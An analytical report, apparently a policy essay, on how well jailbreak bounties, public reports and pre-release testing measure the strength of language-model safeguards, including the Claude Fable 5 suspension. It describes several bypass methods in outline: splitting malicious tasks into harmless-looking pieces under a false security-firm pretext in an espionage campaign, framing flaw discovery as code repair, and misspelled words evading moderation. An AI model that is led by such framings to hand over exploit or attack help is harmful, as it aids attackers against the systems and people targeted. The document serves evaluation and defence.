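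A criminal group that expected to steal millions with a secret jailbreak might value it far above $50,000. It would also want the jailbreak to keep working, whereas a developer pays for reports so that it can fix the flaw. Even an honest participant may be tempted to hold back a technique that seems likely to work on the next model, when the reward may be higher. There is no good public evidence on how often this happens. Developers also choose whom to invite, and Anthropic selected people for its first bounty partly on their ethical judgement. This is sensible when participants are given questions about weapons, but it makes them less like the attackers Anthropic worries about most.

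Payment also affects how much detail people try to extract in an attack. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants had little reason to improve an answer once it was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, since they had already earned the money for it. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer that was at least three quarters as detailed as the unguarded model's.

A bounty's rules can exclude methods that a real attacker would use. In its GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties, OpenAI required the winning prompt to work from a fresh chat without triggering any moderation. This rule rewards the most dangerous kind of jailbreak, one that anybody could copy and use unnoticed. It gives much less reward for succeeding after several blocks or using a different technique for each question, though a patient attacker with spare accounts could do either. Other conditions, particularly free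 access and quick feedback, make the task easier than a real attack, so a bounty's results may overstate some risks and understate others.

### Counting what was found

When Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the first bounty, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to making that the goal. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

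Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because they were mainly concerned about people without scientific training, who cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one and would need reliable, detailed help at nearly every stage of making a weapon. As an illustration, they assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful participant. If the attacker needed ten such answers and the steps were independent, the chance of getting them all would be about 0.6%.

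This is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the worst kind, but the others can still be harmful. Someone with a scientific education may need help with only two or three steps. A less expert attacker could find some of the missing answers in a textbook or get them from another model. A technique that gets an answer about one step is also more likely to work on similar steps.

The number of universal jailbreaks also depends on the tester's threshold. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions, but in the bounty they looked for one that worked on all ten. FAR.AI's threshold of more than three quarters would require only eight. Nine reports had jailbreaks that worked on more than six questions at half detail, and some of these might have counted as universal if FAR.AI had accepted that level of detail. The threshold also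 matters for the January 2026 system, where the one serious jailbreak must have worked on either six or seven of the eight questions. Seven would meet FAR.AI's threshold, but neither number would meet Anthropic's.

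## What has been found after release

OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its most capable model, at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 that afternoon, someone using the name Pliny the Prompter posted a jailbreak for it on X. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, anyone could use the jailbreak by copying its text into ChatGPT, until OpenAI blocked it.

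Pliny needed no invitation and had no list of questions to answer. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can attack any part of it for as long as the account stays open. These attackers can find flaws that a bounty's rules would exclude, but their findings are harder to judge because there is usually no set way to score them and nobody to check them.

### Eight models and their records

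The table below covers eight major models released since August 2025. A bypass counts as confirmed if the developer, a government institute or an independent group with a published scoring method has verified it. It counts as disputed if the developer has contested it, and as claimed if it rests only on the word of whoever reported it. A dash means no comparable figure or report is known. Earlier reports may exist for any of these models, so each interval is an upper limit on how long the first bypass took.

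Some of the sources are weak. The entries for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 depend on *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions*, an unsigned article on a small website called Intelligibberish. The entry for Claude Fable 5 draws on *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026), from the Japanese technology outlet @IT.

| Model and release | Test result or claim at launch | Public report of a bypass | Days after release | What was shown | Status |
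|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), 7 August 2025 | AISI attacked the biology safeguards with privileged access | WIRED, date not given | Unknown | Misspelled words led to explicit content and slurs | Claimed only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 5 February 2026 | Refused about 14% of AI safety research questions, down from about 60% | AIM Intelligence, February 2026 | About 5 | Instructions said to cover sarin and smallpox | Claimed only |
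| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), by March 2026 | — | FAR.AI, July 2026 | More than 90 | Universal jailbreak for under $300 | Confirmed by FAR.AI |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 9 June 2026 | Any universal jailbreak meant to be slow and costly to find | Pliny, by 11 June 2026 | 2 at most | Answers said to help exploit software flaws | Disputed by Anthropic |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI), by July 2026 | — | FAR.AI, July 2026 | Unknown | Universal jailbreak in every field tested for $58 | Confirmed by FAR.AI |
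| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), 9 July 2026 | AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round and expected more | — | — | — | No confirmed report |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), July 2026 | — | — | — | — | No known report |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 3 September 2026 | Four private teams found no qualifying jailbreak | — | — | — | No known report |

The table omits GPT-5.5 because AISI found a universal jailbreak for it during an arranged test of its safeguards, which OpenAI then changed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also describes the jailbreak.

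The table also omits open-weight models. Users can remove their safeguards, so a late jailbreak report would show only that nobody had chosen to write one sooner.

### How good the evidence is

The claim about Claude Opus 4.6 is the most alarming in the table. AIM Intelligence, a security firm in Seoul, announced that it had obtained detailed instructions for making the nerve gas sarin and the smallpox virus in only 30 minutes. If the instructions were accurate, this was a serious failure in the field that developers defend hardest. But no independent specialist is known to have checked them, and Anthropic had not responded publicly when Intelligibberish reported the claim. A model can produce a confident, step-by-step answer that would fail in a laboratory. A security firm also gains publicity from a quick success against a famous product.

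Intelligibberish links the failure to an earlier change by Anthropic, which had cut the model's refusals of questions about AI safety research from about 60% to 14%. The article argues that this gave users a way to get dangerous content. That is a guess, because a developer can make a model answer more questions about AI safety research without making it answer more questions about nerve gas.

The article also argues that Anthropic's own testers either missed the flaw or found it and released the model anyway, but Anthropic could instead have expected flaws of this general kind without knowing of this one. It concentrates its testing on universal jailbreaks and says openly that narrower ones will remain.

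GPT-5 shows that what is found after a release can differ greatly from what was tested before it. Before the release, AISI searched for universal jailbreaks in biology. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations and have individual protections switched off, so that it could attack the others separately. The bypass that WIRED reported required none of this access. A misspelled sexual term was enough to get explicit content past the moderation. This is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it isn't evidence of whether the biology safeguards worked.

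Press reports often list such findings together. Intelligibberish, for example, lists the GPT-5 test alongside a case in which researchers got Google's Gemini to make images of conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination. The model apparently offered no resistance, in which case there was no safeguard to bypass. A reader who counted the items in the list would give that result the same weight as instructions for a chemical weapon.

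Repeated reports of a jailbreak can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. @IT took Pliny's claim about Fable 5 from another news site, GBHackers on Security, which was relaying Pliny's own account. @IT added that there was no evidence at the time of anyone using the model in a real attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) states without qualification that people had got round the restriction. Neither piece reports a second test. The table lists the claim as disputed because of Anthropic's reply about its separate classifiers.

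The results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are better supported. FAR.AI both found the jailbreaks and judged them, but others can examine its method, and it reported failures as well as successes.

The clearest weakness found outside OpenAI after GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release was its low refusal rate on high-risk biology questions asked without a jailbreak. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of these questions, while the best models refused more than 90%. A record of bypasses leaves out such cases, even though getting a dangerous answer by asking plainly is easier than having to search for a trick.

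One plausible reason there is no known report about GPT-6 Astra is that reusing known attacks was unlikely to work. Before launch, OpenAI ran previously reported cyber jailbreaks against Astra, and none produced a working attack that met OpenAI's criteria. Systematic variations on established attacks failed too. There may still be new, unpublished techniques, since OpenAI's own testers found some.

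### The technique withheld in July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Pliny announced another jailbreak technique but withheld the details, and nobody is known to have confirmed it. Nobody has publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol since that month either. AISI found its universal jailbreaks of Sol before the launch. It expected to find more, so one probably existed on launch day, but this is a well-informed forecast, not a finding.

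If a powerful technique works, withholding it is the responsible choice, because publication would make it available to everyone at once. But withholding it also prevents outsiders from checking which models it affects, how many subjects it covers or how good the answers are. Pliny's record gives the claim some credibility, since anyone could try the GPT-4o prompt in 2024 and see that it worked. The dispute over Fable 5 weakens that credibility, because it concerned whether Pliny had beaten the whole system or only one layer of it.

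Pliny could have a secret technique checked by demonstrating it to AISI or another trusted tester, on questions that the tester chose. The tester could then announce the result without describing the method. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the text would be easier, but it would prove only that Pliny had the text on a given date, not that it worked. Delay makes any check harder, because developers keep changing their safeguards and a technique that worked in July may fail by the time somebody tests it.

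Jailbreakers can also report their findings to the developer, but some skilled attackers do not take part in developers' programmes. On Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, the jailbreaker Pliny discussed the reasons for staying out of a $30,000 Anthropic bounty. The episode covers complaints that Anthropic's public challenge had software faults, poor judging and changing goals, as well as a demand that the company publish the data. Whether or not these complaints are justified, one of the most active public jailbreakers was working outside the process through which Anthropic verifies most of its reports.

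### A confirmed case of misuse

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible. The group targeted about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

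The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and built a system in which Claude worked with little supervision. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. To get past the safeguards, the attackers split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and they posed as a legitimate security company testing its defences. Latent Space describes the arrangement as one jailbroken agent handing out pieces of a malicious job to others, and credits Pliny with predicting the method 11 months before the disclosure.

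Splitting up the work in this way exploits the weakness that Glukhov and colleagues described in theory in 2023. The campaign is also relevant to OpenAI's argument that long attacks favour the defender. The attackers made thousands of requests, which gave Anthropic a pattern to detect but did not protect every target. Over the following ten days, the company investigated, banned the accounts it identified and notified the organisations affected.

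Claude's mistakes hindered the attackers, who had to check its results because it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery. These mistakes came from the model's limited ability rather than a safeguard, so they offer less protection as models improve.

The evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which is best placed to know what happened because it has the records of what its model did. Anthropic had to admit that its safeguards had failed, but its account also advertised how capable Claude was. Some outside security researchers objected that the company had released no technical traces they could use to check the account. The case counts as confirmed in the table because the developer verified it, but no outsider has published a full reconstruction.

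### Four rates

The table supports four separate rates. The middle column counts only confirmed reports, while the last column also includes disputed reports and those that are only claimed. Neither column includes the technique withheld in July.

| What was found | Confirmed | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any bypass | 2 of 8 models | 5 of 8 |
| A bypass in a high-risk field | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| A universal jailbreak | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
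| Known harmful use | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The espionage campaign does not appear in the last row because it took place before Anthropic released any of the Claude models in the table. The zero means only that none of the listed reports documents harmful use, not that safeguards have always prevented it.

Eight models are too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample, two confirmed cases out of eight would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%, with 95% confidence. In fact, they are famous models that attracted attention. The two confirmed cases also come from one FAR.AI study and the same toolkit, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Adding more models would help only to a limited extent, because some share safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same safeguards it had built for their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so a flaw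 in the classifiers outside the model might well carry over from one generation to the next.

The models have also been open to attack for different lengths of time, GPT-5 for more than a year longer than Astra. A fair comparison would count bypasses over the same period after each release, but only three of the eight rows have even a rough interval.

More systematic work suggests that the table's confirmed rate for universal jailbreaks is much too low. The rate rises with the thoroughness of the search, from a quarter in the table to half in FAR.AI's tests and every system in AISI's. The models differ between these groups, so thoroughness may not explain the whole difference, but a low count in the public record is poor evidence that a safeguard is strong.

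If any bypass counts, including a misspelled word that produced explicit content, the true bypass rate for general-purpose models is probably close to 100%. A rate that broad would be almost useless to a government or a customer trying to judge the danger.

### Why better rates are not available

Ordinary software has a public catalogue of known flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which has numbered each flaw since 1999. Anyone can look up which versions of a product a flaw affects. Jailbreaks have no equivalent that all developers use. Two reports of the same trick may therefore count as two discoveries, and one report may cover several tricks. It may also be unclear from a report whether the jailbreak worked on a consumer product with every safeguard running or on a version with fewer.

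A common classification of attacks would make jailbreak reports easier to compare, though someone would still have to collect them. MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, released a jailbreak testing framework in February 2026 that begins by classifying attacks. According to Intelligibberish, the framework's early results showed that existing tests miss many of the methods people use in practice.

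Failed attempts are missing too. Anthropic could count them in its private bounties, but when somebody posts a jailbreak on social media, nobody outside the company knows how many people had tried. A working example proves that a bypass exists but doesn't show how hard it was to find.

Developers could supply some of the missing figures, because they have records of users' conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the replies that broke its policies. It estimated, for instance, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would count as harassment. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the rates in real use, but they were less accurate for rarer kinds of content.

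This method produces a real rate because the total includes all the harmless conversations, but it is less suited to counting jailbreaks. The conversations come from users of an older model who had agreed to share their data, so they can't include attacks that people invent for the new one. Serious misuse is also rarer than harassment, so the estimates would be least reliable for the misuse that matters most. It would be more useful to compare the number of confirmed bypasses after release with the number of accounts that appeared to be looking for one. Developers already monitor accounts for repeated bypass attempts.

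Public reports overrepresent successful jailbreaks. A person who jailbreaks a new model on launch day gets attention, as does a security firm that can name a famous product in its announcement, while someone who spends a week on the same model and fails has nothing to post. Most people also begin trying as soon as a model is released, so how early jailbreaks are reported depends as much on when the search started as on how weak the safeguards are.

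The public record also leaves out jailbreaks that people keep secret. Private bounties are usually confidential, so a developer may know of several universal jailbreaks that were never published. Criminals and intelligence services have stronger reasons for secrecy, especially about their best techniques. The espionage campaign became public only because Anthropic noticed it and chose to disclose it. Publicity therefore probably inflates the number of minor and unverified claims, while secrecy hides universal jailbreaks and real misuse, and no one outside the companies can correct for either.

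## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government learned of a way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. The technique that led to the withdrawal was much weaker than the jailbreaks most testers had been looking for, and some specialists said it was not a jailbreak.

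### What testers had found by 9 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. In April, it had restricted an earlier Mythos model to this group because that model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on tests such as exploit development.

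The table shows the main outside tests of the cyber safeguards, as summarised in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on specific tasks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | Failed to get help creating ransomware |
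| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful answers to single requests |
| AISI | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some multi-step work |

10a Labs and Trajectory Labs attacked Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards around it, rather than the product Anthropic sold, and Trajectory Labs faced an earlier version of those safeguards. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker, which succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable itself and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, though most of the tasks were simple.

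AISI came closest to a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours it had a technique that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, the technique also worked when the model was using tools over several steps, but AISI had not completed a long attack. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief initial window. AISI warned against judging the safeguards' strength by how long this took, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

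### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was an early member of Project Glasswing. Amazon's researchers tested Fable in the first days after release, found a way round the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

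Accounts of what happened the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, without details of the threat (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). David Sacks, who advised the administration on AI, wrote that it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). The two sides may partly be describing the same conversations differently, since Anthropic considered the finding minor and the government did not.

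Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. Under US rules, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology also counts as an export, so the order covered foreign customers everywhere and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

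Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

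### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon has declined to discuss its exchanges with the government, so most of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

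Moussouris explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the job as a repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

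On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company's 12 June statement did not include this, and Moussouris does not mention it. All three accounts may still describe the same material, because a script that tests a fix often has to try to trigger the original flaw.

This overlap makes the task dual use. Suppose a hospital uses a free program to receive files from patients, and a mistake in the program lets a stranger run commands on the hospital's computer. A technician asks a model to repair the program. The model has to find the faulty lines before it can rewrite them. A careful technician will also want a test that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one.

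An attacker can download the same program, make the same request, and ignore the repair. The attacker then knows where the flaw is and has a test that triggers it. Any hospital that has not yet installed a repaired version is exposed. In *Fix this code*, Kahn (2026) points out that Amazon's technique required the model to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could potentially use the same process to look for weaknesses.

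After triggering a flaw in a test, an attacker must still enter a hospital's network, avoid detection and steal its records. The attacker's requests at these later stages differ more from the technician's, so a classifier has more to detect. Mythos had seemed most alarming at these stages because it could find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack without help. Amazon's technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock this ability.

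After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block, which follows roughly the same progression. They should block malware, concealment and data theft, which help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block exploit development and break-in testing, even though security professionals do both every day, because the classifiers cannot distinguish authorized users from unauthorized ones. Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as a harmless use.

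Finding flaws falls between these groups, and Anthropic's rule for it depends on how hard the flaw is to find. Fable should not find flaws that other widely available models would miss. Finding easier ones is low-risk, although the classifiers still block many such requests as a safety margin. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to a new request, because it may not be clear how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and the person asking for a repair may not know there is a flaw.

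Fable's safeguards could respond more to a request's wording than to its danger. According to SC Media, security specialist Matt Suiche complained that even asking Fable to write secure code triggered them. Yet Amazon's researchers got the model to identify flaws by asking it to fix code. The classifiers were therefore both too strict and too loose on closely related tasks.

### Whether the safeguards had failed

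Sacks made the government's case in a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026). He wrote that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's cyber abilities would get them. Officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

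Officials had good reasons to take the report seriously. Anthropic had spent two months warning about what Mythos could do, and a respected company had found a bypass within about two days of the launch. That Friday, officials could not be sure how much further the technique might go. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access.

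But Sacks treats the safeguards as a single barrier that is either intact or broken. Amazon's technique got past them for one kind of request, and no public account suggests that it also got the model to help with breaking into networks or stealing data. Some officials seem to have blurred the difference between a partial and a complete bypass from the start. One said that the government acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mythos 5, the version Anthropic supplied to selected defenders, did not have Fable's strict cyber safeguards.

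Anthropic's main reply was that weaker models could do the same things. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. It also asked eight models to reproduce the one exploit demonstration, and all of them could, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is a strong reply, especially because when Fable blocks a customer's request, the customer gets an answer from Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. If Anthropic's tests are right, someone who used Amazon's technique gained little or nothing over someone who accepted the block.

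Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level ability is better supported for the examples in the report than for every program that someone might submit. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which are useful for checking whether a model complies but of little use for measuring the limits of its ability. A known flaw may have appeared in the model's training data, and a planted one may be easy to spot. To measure the danger, testers would need to give Fable code with difficult, unpublished flaws, ask for repairs, and compare the results with those from Opus 4.8, but the public accounts describe no such test.

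The technique was narrow in that it produced one kind of help, but people can ask for repairs to almost any software. If it had worked on difficult flaws as well as easy ones, an attacker could have used it on one program after another.

Moussouris rejected the word "jailbreak" and called the technique "Defense Oriented Prompting" (Ma, 2026, *It's not a jailbreak*). She thought the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model that couldn't answer them would be worse at repairing code and checking the repairs. She also argued that controls on US models would do nothing about foreign and open-weight ones, many of which she expected to match Fable within months.

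Her argument is more convincing about where the boundary should be than about whether Amazon's researchers crossed it. Fable refused when they asked it directly to look for flaws, but revealed the flaws when they asked for repairs. So they did get past a safeguard, even if it blocked something defenders should have. Anthropic did not go as far as she did. It accepted that the technique bypassed Fable's safeguards, but called it a borderline case that gave access only to routine defensive work. By that description, it was a minor jailbreak, confined to the safety margin.

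The exploit demonstration fits that description less easily. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk tasks that Fable should block, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Even Haiku 4.5 can write such a demonstration, so it may be too elementary to matter, but a harmless failure doesn't mean the safeguard worked as intended.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They accepted that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that other models could do similar work. Moussouris, who also signed, pointed out that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is good evidence of what defenders could already do with other models but not a second review of Amazon's finding.

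Other commentators, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, saw the bypass as a failure. Before the suspension, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks had told SC Media that such protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the dangerous ability remains in the underlying model. Anthropic had promised something close to this for universal jailbreaks, that its safeguards would slow attackers down. Amazon did not need much time or many resources to find its technique, but the technique was not universal.

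The government's reaction is also a poor guide to how serious the bypass was, because its relations with Anthropic were already bad. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had widened access to Mythos beyond a list they had approved. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had anything to do with the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours stricter oversight of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

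### Which claims others checked

Amazon demonstrated the bypass, Anthropic reviewed it and trained a classifier against it, and Moussouris read the report, so its existence is not in doubt. Moussouris appears to have assessed the report without repeating the tests, so her account independently confirms what Amazon's researchers claimed, but not how reliably the technique worked.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models has less outside support. The company says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, but neither is known to have published its own comparison. The signatories' experience with other models makes the result plausible. Anyone with Amazon's test material could easily check it, but the material is not public.

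The government has published even less. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre for advanced AI. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. The S&P Global (2026) report on the hearing does not mention him presenting any findings from CAISI.

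The only public account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the assessment but attributes it to Anthropic, so it is not independent confirmation. CAISI is not known to have published its methods, results or test dates.

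If Anthropic reported this view accurately, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. Both are possible, because a safeguard can resist serious attacks and still mishandle a borderline request. The specialists' view is much harder to reconcile with Sacks's suggestion that the guardrails had failed and exposed Mythos. The missing dates matter because the department would have had a favourable result from before 12 June when it issued the order, whereas a later result could have contributed to its decision to lift the controls.

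### What the tests were looking for

Before the launch, testers mostly tried to make Fable carry out attacks, and what mattered above all was whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. Repairing code with known flaws is not an attack, so a bounty hunter who got Fable to do it might reasonably have thought it not worth reporting.

The same answer could count as a success in another test. A developer checking whether safeguards block too much would pass a model that repairs faulty code, but one checking whether they block too little would fail a model that reveals flaws after refusing to look for them. Which result is right depends on whether the model should give that answer, and searching for jailbreaks can't settle that. In June 2026, Anthropic, Moussouris and the government would have decided it differently.

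The tests had already shown that partial bypasses existed. The public bounty had produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and "more dual-use". AISI's technique looks more serious than Amazon's, since it covered exploitation as well as discovery and worked over several steps, although the details of both remain private. Anthropic disclosed the test results when it launched the model. According to a source close to the company quoted by Axios, Anthropic had also told the government several times that the release was coming, and the government had not objected.

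A less serious finding therefore led to the model's withdrawal, although a more serious one was already on record when it went on sale. The difference seems to lie mainly in how the findings were reported. AISI's was a qualified sentence in a long launch post, while Amazon's came from the chief executive of a large company in a call to the Treasury Secretary. Officials had no agreed scale for comparing the two. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended soon afterwards that the government set up one place to receive jailbreak reports and a regular process for judging their severity. Anthropic began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for much the same reason.

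Another thousand hours of searching for universal jailbreaks would probably not have prevented the dispute. A more useful test would have presented tasks that the classifiers block as ordinary programming work and recorded what Fable then revealed that Opus 4.8 could not. Such a test would probably have found many small leaks. It would also have given Anthropic evidence of how much they mattered before the launch, when it had more than 90 minutes to explain them.

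Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that, during the talks, government officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which is security in the strictest sense. The government lifted the controls without getting such guardrails. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, by its own measurement, and promised US evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It made no such promise to AISI, which later had no chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

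## Why a limited test period misses flaws

Testers can miss a jailbreak even when they know exactly what they are looking for, because finding one takes luck as well as skill. The chance of a miss depends on how hard the flaw is to find and how many hours people spend looking. On release day, everyone with an account can start looking, not just a limited group of testers, so the public could find jailbreaks early even if the developer had tested carefully.

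### One flaw and a thousand hours

Suppose a safeguard has a single flaw, and people find it at a constant rate of 0.0003 per hour of effort, or about once in 3,300 hours. The chance that nobody finds it in t hours of testing is e^(−0.0003t). For 1,000 hours this is e^(−0.3), or 74%, so the developer will probably release the model with the flaw. If the public then spends 10,000 hours attacking the model, the chance that somebody finds it is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.

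On launch day, 5,000 people could put in 10,000 hours by each spending two hours trying to jailbreak the model. The table gives the same calculation for easier and harder flaws.

| Average effort to find the flaw | Flaw survives 1,000 test hours | Public then finds it within 10,000 hours | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Under 0.01% | Almost 100% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | Almost 100% | 37% |
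| 3,333 hours | 74% | 95% | 70% |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 63% | 57% |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 10% | 9% |

Early jailbreaks come mostly from flaws of medium difficulty, because testers catch the easy ones and the public seldom finds the hardest. With these hours of testing and public effort, a flaw that takes around 4,200 hours to find is the most likely to get past testers and then be found by the public, with a chance of about 72%.

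A test that finds no flaws still gives a rough upper limit on the discovery rate. If n hours of searching find nothing, the rate is unlikely to be above 3/n per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have found something. The 3 comes from solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 for the rate λ, which gives λ ≈ 3/n.

The public bounty on Claude Fable 5, for example, ran for an estimated 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one every 333 hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours of public effort would yield about 30. The true rate may be far lower, but the bounty alone can't show that. To support a claim of less than one jailbreak per 10,000 hours, a developer would need 30,000 hours of testing without finding one, or about 15 years of full-time work by one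 person. Even then, the claim would cover only attackers who search the way the testers did.

### Many flaws, with repairs

A real safeguard probably has many flaws, and the developer repairs the ones that testers report. Engineers estimate how much a system improves during this process with reliability-growth models, which the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) examines as a tool for buying military equipment. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, offer a model that needs very little data. They consider a flaw that people find at a rate of λ per hour. After t hours of testing it matters only if it has survived, so on average it adds

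λ × e^(−λt)

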